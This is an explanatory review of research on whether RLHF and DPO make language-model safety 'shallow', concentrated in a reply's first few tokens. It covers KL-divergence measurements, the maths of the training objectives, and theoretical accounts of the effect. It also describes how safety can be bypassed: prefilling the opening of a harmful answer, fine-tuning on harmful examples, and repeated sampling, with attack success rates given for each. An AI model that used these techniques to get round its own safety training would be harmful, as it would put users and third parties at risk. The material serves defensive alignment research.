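# Does RLHF and DPO training leave a language model's safety behaviour shallow?

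## What does it mean to call a model's safety behaviour shallow?

Researchers call a language model's safety alignment shallow when safety training mainly changes the first few words of its replies. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that such training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal and does little to change the rest of the reply.

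Calling a model's safety behaviour shallow is different from claiming that it sits in the network's early layers, and the two claims need different evidence. Readers often confuse them because "depth" also refers to the number of layers in a neural network. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model generates text and what the training does.

### Tokens and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token reply requires running the model 300 times.

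In each pass, the computation goes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer layer as a self-attention module, a feed-forward network, and the normalisation and residual connections that go with them. Self-attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The residual connections add each result to what came in, so each layer adjusts a running set of numbers (the activations) and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into probabilities for the next token.

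"Early tokens" and "early layers" refer to different parts of a model's computation. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the research on this subject, has 32 layers. Its computation for a 300-token reply can be pictured as a grid of 9,600 cells, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, the first layer at the bottom. The model works up one column to produce a token, then starts at the bottom of the next, so every token, including the first, is the product of all 32 layers. The first five tokens form a strip down the left side of the grid, which spans every layer and contains 160 cells. The first eight layers form a band along the bottom, which spans every token and contains 2,400 cells. The strip and the band share 40 cells.

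Each layer uses the same weights in every column, so a change to the weights of layer 3 can alter the predictions at both token 1 and token 250. Each token, once chosen, also becomes input to all the columns on its right, so an opening phrase can steer a whole reply.

### Base models, aligned models and the training between them

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name and then continued into unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin,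 Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) notes that base models also tend to repeat the question or add new ones.

An aligned model is a base model that has been further trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat is the aligned version of Llama-2-7B. Because the two share a vocabulary, researchers can compare their predictions token by token.

The first stage of that training is SFT, in which the model imitates example replies. For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$, it minimises

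$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the length of the reply. Lambert describes this as a per-token update and contrasts it with RLHF, which adjusts the model at the level of whole responses.

The standard RLHF recipe is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI work behind InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. From the rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, higher for replies that people would prefer. The language model then generated replies to further prompts, the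 reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to raise the score. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $y$ is a reply the model being trained has just generated, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its own weights $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over replies has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model gives reliable scores only for text similar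 to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards high-scoring replies that read badly.

DPO reaches for the same optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the known solution to the objective above. For a reward $r$, the best model $\pi_r$ multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

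$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible replies and is very costly to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between pairs, makes the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that a team can compute directly from pairs of replies:

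$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ holds prompts with pairs of replies, $y_w$ is the reply the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The margin $m$ measures how much more strongly the model in training favours the preferred reply over the rejected one than the reference model does. When training starts from the reference model, $m$ is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs the model currently orders wrongly.

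Nothing in either formula concerns safety. A model learns to refuse because its data contain refusals, either as example replies or as the preferred half of a pair. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training when it conflicted with avoiding harm, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in their final evaluations. The formulas also don't specify which layers or which positions in the reply should change, so researchers have to measure where the change occurs.

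### Measuring refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and it can be long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" and runs to 325 tokens.

To see where in a reply two models differ, researchers compute the per-token KL divergence. They feed the same prompt $x$ and the same reply text $y$ to both models, stop before position $k$, and compare the predictions for the next token:

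$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible at position 1, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the two models give identical probabilities at position 50, the divergence there is zero. The penalty in the RLHF objective is the same kind of divergence, but it is summed over the model's own replies and uses the SFT model in place of the base model.

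The choice of reply text matters. Lin and colleagues used replies that the aligned model had generated, while Qi and colleagues used harmful answers because they wanted to know what the aligned model predicts once a harmful answer has begun.

A prefill is a more direct probe. The tester writes the start of the model's reply, and the model must continue from there. On the grid, the tester fills in the first few columns and sees how the model fills in the rest. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too.

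The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given test. Qi and colleagues ran 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade each output from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s. (When there is no attack, they call the same figure the harmfulness rate.) Counting the 4s as well could give a higher rate for the same outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that the result also depends on the threat model, the number of attempts and the defences in place. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Attack success rates from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare.

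### What "shallow" can mean

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it changes the base model's predictions "only over the very first few output tokens", which is enough to produce a basic refusal. Shallow here refers to token depth, meaning how many tokens into a reply safety training still changes what the model does. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same sense and looks for the cause in how models continue text they have already begun.

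Layer depth refers to where the computation behind refusal happens in the stack of layers between input and output. Calling safety behaviour shallow in this sense means claiming that a few layers, or the early ones, produce it. Researchers have not settled on the right unit for locating safety. Li and colleagues compare proposals that locate it in single weights, in neurons (rows or columns of a weight matrix), in a run of consecutive layers, or in the small add-on matrices that some fine-tuning methods use. Only one of these proposals concerns whole layers, and it locates safety in the middle of the stack.

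Safety behaviour can be shallow in tokens without depending on only a few layers, and the reverse is also possible, as two imaginary models show. In the first, all 32 layers help to recognise a harmful request and turn it into a refusal, but the effect wears off after the fifth token, and the predictions then match the base model's. In the second, a handful of weights in layer 3 push the model's predictions towards refusal throughout the reply, whatever the reply already contains.

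Researchers can test depth across token positions with prefills and per-token KL divergence, which need only the model's outputs. To study layers, they have to intervene inside the network. For instance, activation patching copies internal activations from one run into another to see which parts cause a behaviour, and weight transplantation copies selected weights from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart to see which ones carry refusal over. Researchers can't use a prefill test to find which layers produce refusal, and if they patch only at the first reply token, they don't learn what happens at the fiftieth.

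People also call safety training shallow when it alters the weights only slightly, or when a little further training undoes it. These two properties are distinct, since brief fine-tuning might undo even a large change to the weights. Qi and colleagues mention survival under later fine-tuning as a dimension of depth separate from theirs. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) treats safety as a choice between complying and refusing, together with a stock of standard refusals, and suggests that a small number of neurons can implement it. Those neurons might be scattered through all 32 layers and act on every token, so safety that is shallow in this sense need not be confined to a few layers or to the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that safety breaks easily under fine-tuning partly because so much of it rests on the first few tokens, but that causal claim needs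 its own evidence.

### From the superficial alignment hypothesis to shallow safety alignment

The idea grew out of a broader one about what any training after pretraining achieves. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 selected prompts and replies, without RLHF, and found that people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Safety was a minor part of this work, as only 13 of the 1,000 prompts were toxic or malevolent. Later that year, Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and aligned models at each position in a reply. They reported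 that the differences were mostly in stylistic tokens, including stock refusal phrases, and shrank as the reply went on. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues extended the comparison to harmful requests, linked the pattern to known attacks and named it shallow safety alignment.

The parent hypothesis is still in dispute. Lambert considers it wrong for present-day models, because base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the dispute to a missing definition. Supporters had variously cited how few examples, how few parameters or how simple a prompt it takes to adapt a model. The paper replaces these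 with one measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, and restates the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes that program short for many otherwise complex tasks. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Post-training still makes a large difference under this definition, because getting the best performance from a model fresh from pretraining could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

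Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "adapted" for models that others call "aligned", to avoid confusion with the safety literature. This is sensible because their hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from. A model could learn much of its mathematical skill after pretraining, which would contradict the hypothesis, and still have safety training that affects only the first five tokens of a reply.

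## Do aligned models change mainly the first few tokens of a reply?

Most of the evidence that aligned models change mainly the first few tokens of a reply comes from a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They studied two pairs of open-weight models, Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Google's Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. They chose these models because they judged the safety training to be the closest available to that of leading commercial systems. They tested the models on 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse.

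The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The refusals may therefore depend mostly on their opening words.

### Base models with a refusal opening supplied

To test this, Qi and colleagues used the base models. Without a prefilled opening, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The team then prefilled each reply with a stock refusal phrase and let the base model continue it.

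| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening words supplied, the aligned Llama model scored 0% and the aligned Gemma model 2.1%. Supplying a few words to the base models therefore closed most of the gap between them and the aligned models. The paper's explanation is that text which begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and models learn this pattern in pretraining.

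A developer could thus get nearly all of the measured safety by teaching a base model to open with a refusal and changing nothing else. The arithmetic of text generation allows this. The probability of a whole harmful reply $h$ is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\prod_{t=2}^{|h|}\pi(h_t\mid x,h_{<t})$$

If training cuts the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole reply becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, stays the same. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token has probability zero and the rest of the reply, given that token, has probability one. Such a model never starts the harmful reply on its own, but always completes it if someone else supplies the first token.

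The results from prefilled base models show only that this shortcut would work. Finding out whether Meta's and Google's training used it requires comparing each aligned model with its base model.

### The per-token KL curve

Qi and colleagues got the harmful replies for this comparison from a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused, which answered each of the 330 requests. They then averaged the KL divergence at each token position across these answers. In both pairs of models, the average starts high and drops steeply after the first few tokens.

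A made-up example shows what the height of the curve means. Take again the case of two possible tokens, one for a refusal and one for an answer. At position 1 the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.10}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.90}\approx 2.16$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Thirty tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model gives the refusal token 0.52 and the base model gives it 0.50:

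$$0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.50}+0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.50}\approx 0.0008$$

The second figure is about 2,700 times smaller. The aligned model nearly always refuses at the first position, where the base model would usually answer. At the later position, the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token.

The curve measures how much the aligned model's predictions differ from the base model's, but not whether the difference makes the model safer. If the two models swapped probabilities at position 1, so that the aligned model gave the refusal token 0.10 and the base model gave it 0.98, the divergence would rise to about 3.20, even though the aligned model would be far less likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues warn about this in the published version of their paper but did not in the June 2024 version. High divergence late in a reply therefore doesn't prove that safety training made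 that part of the reply safer. Low divergence is more informative, because two models with the same predictions will behave the same way.

### Supplying the start of a harmful reply

The prefill experiment measured behaviour directly by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. With no tokens supplied, none of the replies was harmful. The share of harmful replies was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, then fell to 48.2% with 80 and 47.9% with 160.

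Most of the rise came within five tokens, as the shallow account predicts. But the figures do not fit its strictest form, in which safety training has no effect after the opening. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, 43% of the replies fell short of the top harmfulness grade, the only grade counted in the rates. Some of those replies may have been refusals and others poor answers. One would have to run the base model with the same tokens to tell how much of the shortfall comes from safety training. The team also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, because attacks generally succeed more often without it. The rates are therefore closer to a bad case than an average one.

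A model can also stray from its usual opening when no one has written a different one for it. Qi and colleagues reran an earlier exploit that samples many replies under varied settings and keeps the most harmful. It got a harmful answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. They attribute this to the same weakness, since some samples will begin without a refusal by chance.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

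A third line of evidence comes from deliberately breaking a model's safety and checking where the change occurs. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In this set-up, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (weight updates), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The team tracked each token position separately during this training. The SFT loss is high where the model gives the example's token a low probability. If an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the loss there is about 6.9. If it gives a later token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. In the experiment, the loss was much larger over the first few tokens, and so were the gradients, which set how far each update moves the weights. After a few steps, the model's predictions differed most from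 the original aligned model's at those positions.

This is only a correlation between where the predictions moved and the loss of safety. A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that the early tokens matter causally. The team kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, and after full training on the harmful examples the rate was 4.6%, against 88.9% without the constraint. Even so, shallowness is probably only part of why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. A version of the model that Qi and colleagues had trained to refuse even after a harmful start still reached 55.2% after fine-tuning.

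### Where the signal sits in preference data

If training mostly changes the start of a reply, the data may be partly responsible. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different team, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), tested how much of each reply a model needs to see to learn which of two replies people prefer. They cut both replies in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their length, trained reward models on what was left, and scored them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher.

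| Preference data | Full replies | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Discarding the second half of every reply barely reduced performance, and with the RLHFlow data it improved it. Language models wrote the replies in three of the four datasets, and generating each token from the earlier ones might have concentrated the signal near the start. The SHP row is a check on this because people wrote those replies, and it shows the same pattern.

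DPO gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and measured how often a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to those of a standard baseline, correcting for length. The rate was 21.45% before this training, 24.90% after training on full replies and 25.19% after training on only the first half of each reply. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.13%, no improvement on the original rate.

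Cutting the replies in the Skywork data to a quarter of their length lowered the reward model's safety score on RewardBench by less than 2 points, from 82.16 to 80.30, while its score on ordinary chat fell by 21. This would make sense if the preferred reply in a safety pair is usually a refusal, which is recognisable from its first words. Reward models trained on the other two model-written datasets lost about 6.5 points on safety, which fits this explanation less well.

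These results support a looser claim than Qi and colleagues make. Half of a 300-token reply is 150 tokens, far more than the handful that make up a refusal opening, and performance had already begun to decline when replies were cut to a third. The cutting method also has a possible confound, because shortening both replies by the same proportion leaves the longer one longer, and a reward model could still use length as a cue. The study does establish that the useful signal in preference data is concentrated early in the replies, and that a model trained on these data gains little from the last part of a reply.

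### Is the early peak specific to safety?

The KL curve seems to have a similar shape for harmless replies, which weakens it as evidence about safety. Qi, Qiu and colleagues compared a DPO-trained Llama-3 8B model with the SFT model it started from on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The divergence was again high at the start and fell as the reply went on. Lin and colleagues had already found a similar pattern between base and aligned models. At most positions the two ranked the same token first, and where they differed, the aligned model's top token was usually among the base model's top five.

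A likely reason is that there are far more ways to begin a reply than to continue one. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found that they disagree more often where the base model is unsure of the next token. The base model's top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the ones where the two versions disagreed. The first few tokens of a reply are probably among the uncertain ones. If so, any training that teaches a consistent manner of answering will produce an early peak in disagreement.

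Qi and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless tasks. The gradients were again much larger over the first few tokens, because the model was likely to open with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and the training examples went straight to the answer. Ten steps of training on a dialogue-summarising task raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Ten steps on a database-query task raised it to 13.6%. The team suggests that large updates to the polite openings also affect the refusal openings, which occupy the same positions. This remains a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain every result. Training on mathematics problems raised Llama's rate only to 3.3%, and none of the three tasks took the Gemma model above 3%, although the team trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate.

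Post-training commonly produces an early peak in the difference between a model's predictions and the base model's, so finding one on harmful requests reveals little about safety in particular. The concentration matters more for safety than for style because users who want a harmful answer have a reason to interfere with the first words, and the prefill results show how often that succeeds. Users who want a helpful answer have no such reason, and once a reply has begun in the right manner, the base model's own predictions are enough to continue it that way.

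### Does the choice of harmful reply matter?

The shape of the curve doesn't seem to depend on the text used to measure it. The difference between models shrank at later token positions both in the harmful answers used by Qi and colleagues and in the aligned-model replies used by Lin and colleagues.

The low part of the curve is less clear. In the middle of a fluent answer, most tokens are almost determined by the ones before, and any two competent models will predict them similarly. Even a model that was likely to stop might have few natural places to do so. For example, suppose an aligned model can break off only at the end of a sentence, once every 20 tokens, and does so half the time, whereas its base model does so 1% of the time. The divergence is about 1.61 at each sentence end and zero everywhere else, which averages 0.08 per token. Because sentences end at different positions in different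 answers, the averaged curve would look low and almost flat, even though the aligned model would have an 87.5% chance of stopping within three sentences.

A prefill test would show the difference, because the model writes its own continuation and has several chances to stop. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text about half the time, so it doesn't reliably behave like the imaginary model. The prefill result is therefore the main evidence for the claim that safety is shallow, and the curve is secondary.

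### From two small pairs to newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B from early 2024, and the models in both pairs are small. The results show that models from two major developers, with serious safety training, can have safety that fades within a few tokens, but they can't show that RLHF or DPO always has this effect. Each comparison is between the base model and the finished product, so it includes the effects of SFT, preference training and anything else the developer did. Both aligned models also relied on one or two stock phrases to refuse, and a model that refuses in more varied ways might give a different curve.

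Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B with HEx-PHI requests in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The divergence from the base model was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 later on. More than a quarter of the early divergence remained, which suggests that the aligned model had not returned to the base model's behaviour.

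Their prefill results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time when four tokens were supplied and 90.1% of the time with longer openings. If its safety had depended entirely on the first four tokens, the extra ones should have made little difference. With the longer openings, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave harmful answers 85.9% and 96.1% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which the idea of shallow safety was based, had the lowest rate of the four, at 23.0%.

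Bach and colleagues also compared harmful with harmless contexts by counting the tokens that the base model rated as more probable than the aligned model did. The count fell from 45 in the first few positions to 35 after the fifteenth in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. The proportional declines are similar (22% and 17%), which again suggests that much of the pattern is general. The comparison is rough because it used a Llama-3.1 base model and a Llama-3 instruction-tuned one, so some of the difference may come from the change in model generation. Also, only the harmful contexts had an opening designed to get past refusals.

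Two papers from 2026 plot divergence token by token for models trained in newer ways, and neither finds the steep early drop. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before it commits to answering or refusing. The aligned model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that records the decision, and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the base model from the first token to the last, because the base model starts answering at once. This difference in format would have looked like deep safety if the paper had used only the base model for comparison, as Qi and colleagues did.

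*SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions before answering, addresses the problem by measuring divergence from the starting model on both safety data and general data. Divergence stayed high throughout the reply on safety data and very low on general data, so the lasting change was at least specific to safety. Both papers aimed to avoid shallow alignment, so their results are not evidence about ordinary RLHF or DPO. They do show that divergence doesn't have to peak early in a model that writes one token at a time.

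## Why would RLHF and DPO produce this pattern?

Two 2026 papers offer mathematical arguments for why safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model only at positions where the choice of token still affects how harmful the reply will be. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu et al., 2026) argues that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, which leaves SFT and DPO little to teach after the opening. How much either argument explains depends on whether real models and rewards satisfy its assumptions.

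### Expected harm as a running forecast

Young assumes a function that gives every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big]$$

This is the RLHF objective with harm in place of negative reward, the base model as the reference, and $\lambda=1/\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on avoiding harm relative to staying close to the base model.

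Suppose an observer reads a reply one token at a time and forecasts its final harm score after each token. The forecast after token $t$ is

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the model itself might finish the reply. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm of the model's replies to that prompt. After the last token, the forecast equals the actual score. Each token can move the forecast up or down, but the average movement is zero, because an observer who expected the forecast to rise should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

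Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change in the forecast at that position, $I_t=\mathbb{E}[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2]$. Because the forecast is a martingale, its changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information at all positions adds up to the total variance of the harm score. Each position's harm information is therefore its share of that variance.

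Take a reply of two tokens. The model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time. A refusal always ends with a score of 0 and a compliant opening always ends with a score of 1. The forecast starts at 0.1 and jumps to 0 or 1, so the harm information at token 1 is

$$0.9\times(0-0.1)^2+0.1\times(1-0.1)^2=0.09$$

This is all the variance there is, and token 2 carries none.

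Now suppose that token 2 makes half of the replies with compliant openings harmless. The forecast starts at 0.05, then moves to 0 after a refusal or to 0.5 after a compliant opening. Token 1 therefore contributes $0.9\times0.05^2+0.1\times0.45^2=0.0225$ to the variance. Token 2 matters only after a compliant opening, where it moves the forecast up or down by 0.5, so it contributes $0.1\times0.5^2=0.025$. Slightly more than half of the variance now comes from the second token.

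### From the forecast to the gradient

Reinforcement learning estimates how a change in the weights would change expected harm. The standard formula multiplies each reply's harm score by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the direction of weight change that makes that reply more likely, and averages the result over the model's own replies. Both factors can be broken down by token position. The harm score is the average score plus the change in the forecast at each token, and the reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

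Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of positions, and nearly all of these terms average to zero. By the time the model picks token $t$, earlier movements of the forecast have already happened and cannot depend on that choice. Later movements average to zero whichever token it picks. Only the terms that pair a position with itself remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

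The covariance at position $t$ is large when some possible next tokens lead to much more harm than others and a change in the weights can shift probability between them. It is zero if none of the possible next tokens would change the forecast of harm.

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. The main theorem is that positions beyond the horizon contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, because the forecast of harm no longer changes there.

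In the toy example, a separate adjustable number (a logit) controls each of the model's two choices. We can see how sharp the effect is by measuring how fast expected harm changes as each number changes.

| Compliant openings rescued at token 2 | Harm information, token 1 | Harm information, token 2 | Gradient, token 1 | Gradient, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 |
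| 1% | 0.0882 | 0.0010 | 0.0891 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0250 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since few real openings settle a reply's harm completely. For such cases Young proves a bound,

$$\|G_t\|^2\le \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid y_{<t})\cdot \mathrm{tr}\,F_t\big]$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient contribution of position $t$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,F_t$, the trace of the Fisher information, measures how strongly small changes in the weights can move the prediction there. If the Fisher term has a fixed ceiling, the largest possible gradient shrinks with the square root of the harm information, so a hundredfold drop in $I_t$ lowers the ceiling tenfold. The bound does not rank positions exactly. In the bottom row, token 2 has more harm information than token 1 but a smaller gradient.

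### Why the model stops learning about harmful openings

The forecast averages over the model's own continuations, so the harm horizon depends on the model as well as on the harm function. In the top row of the table, token 1 settles the outcome only because this model never stops after a harmful opening. A different model could stop at token 2 and do no harm. Teaching models to stop partway can help only because a harmful opening doesn't fix the harm for every possible model. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this model to stop because it learns from replies the model generates, and none of them stop partway, so there is no such behaviour to reward.

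Learning to refuse at the first token makes this worse. Suppose training has cut compliant openings from 10% of replies to 0.1%, and the model still switches to a refusal after half of them. The gradient at token 2 falls from 0.025 to 0.00025 because compliant openings are now so rare. The model therefore learns little from them, although it is as likely as before to continue complying once it has started.

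*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had proved a related result for whole replies. For any prompt, the expected gradient approaches zero as the standard deviation of the reward across the model's replies approaches zero, even if the average reward is poor. The paper also proved a matching result for PPO, which RLHF commonly uses. In experiments with two small pretrained models, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts of this kind, and reinforcement learning barely improved the replies to them. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, the harmfulness of its replies barely varies, so by this result, reinforcement learning on that request will teach it very little at any position in the reply.

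### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues start from the base model's predictions and do not use a harm score. They say that a model has autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for every text $x$ in it and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

This means that once the model has seen enough of a text, it predicts each further token with near certainty. The argument assumes this holds for both refusals and harmful answers. Real replies are finite, so any reply meets the condition trivially if $t_c$ is placed at its end. The condition is therefore informative only if $t_c$ comes early.

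The next step concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits hardly alter the distribution. The paper proves that the matrix of these sensitivities has a squared size below $2\epsilon$. If $C$ is a ceiling on how fast the logits can change with the weights, the SFT gradient from one late token is then at most

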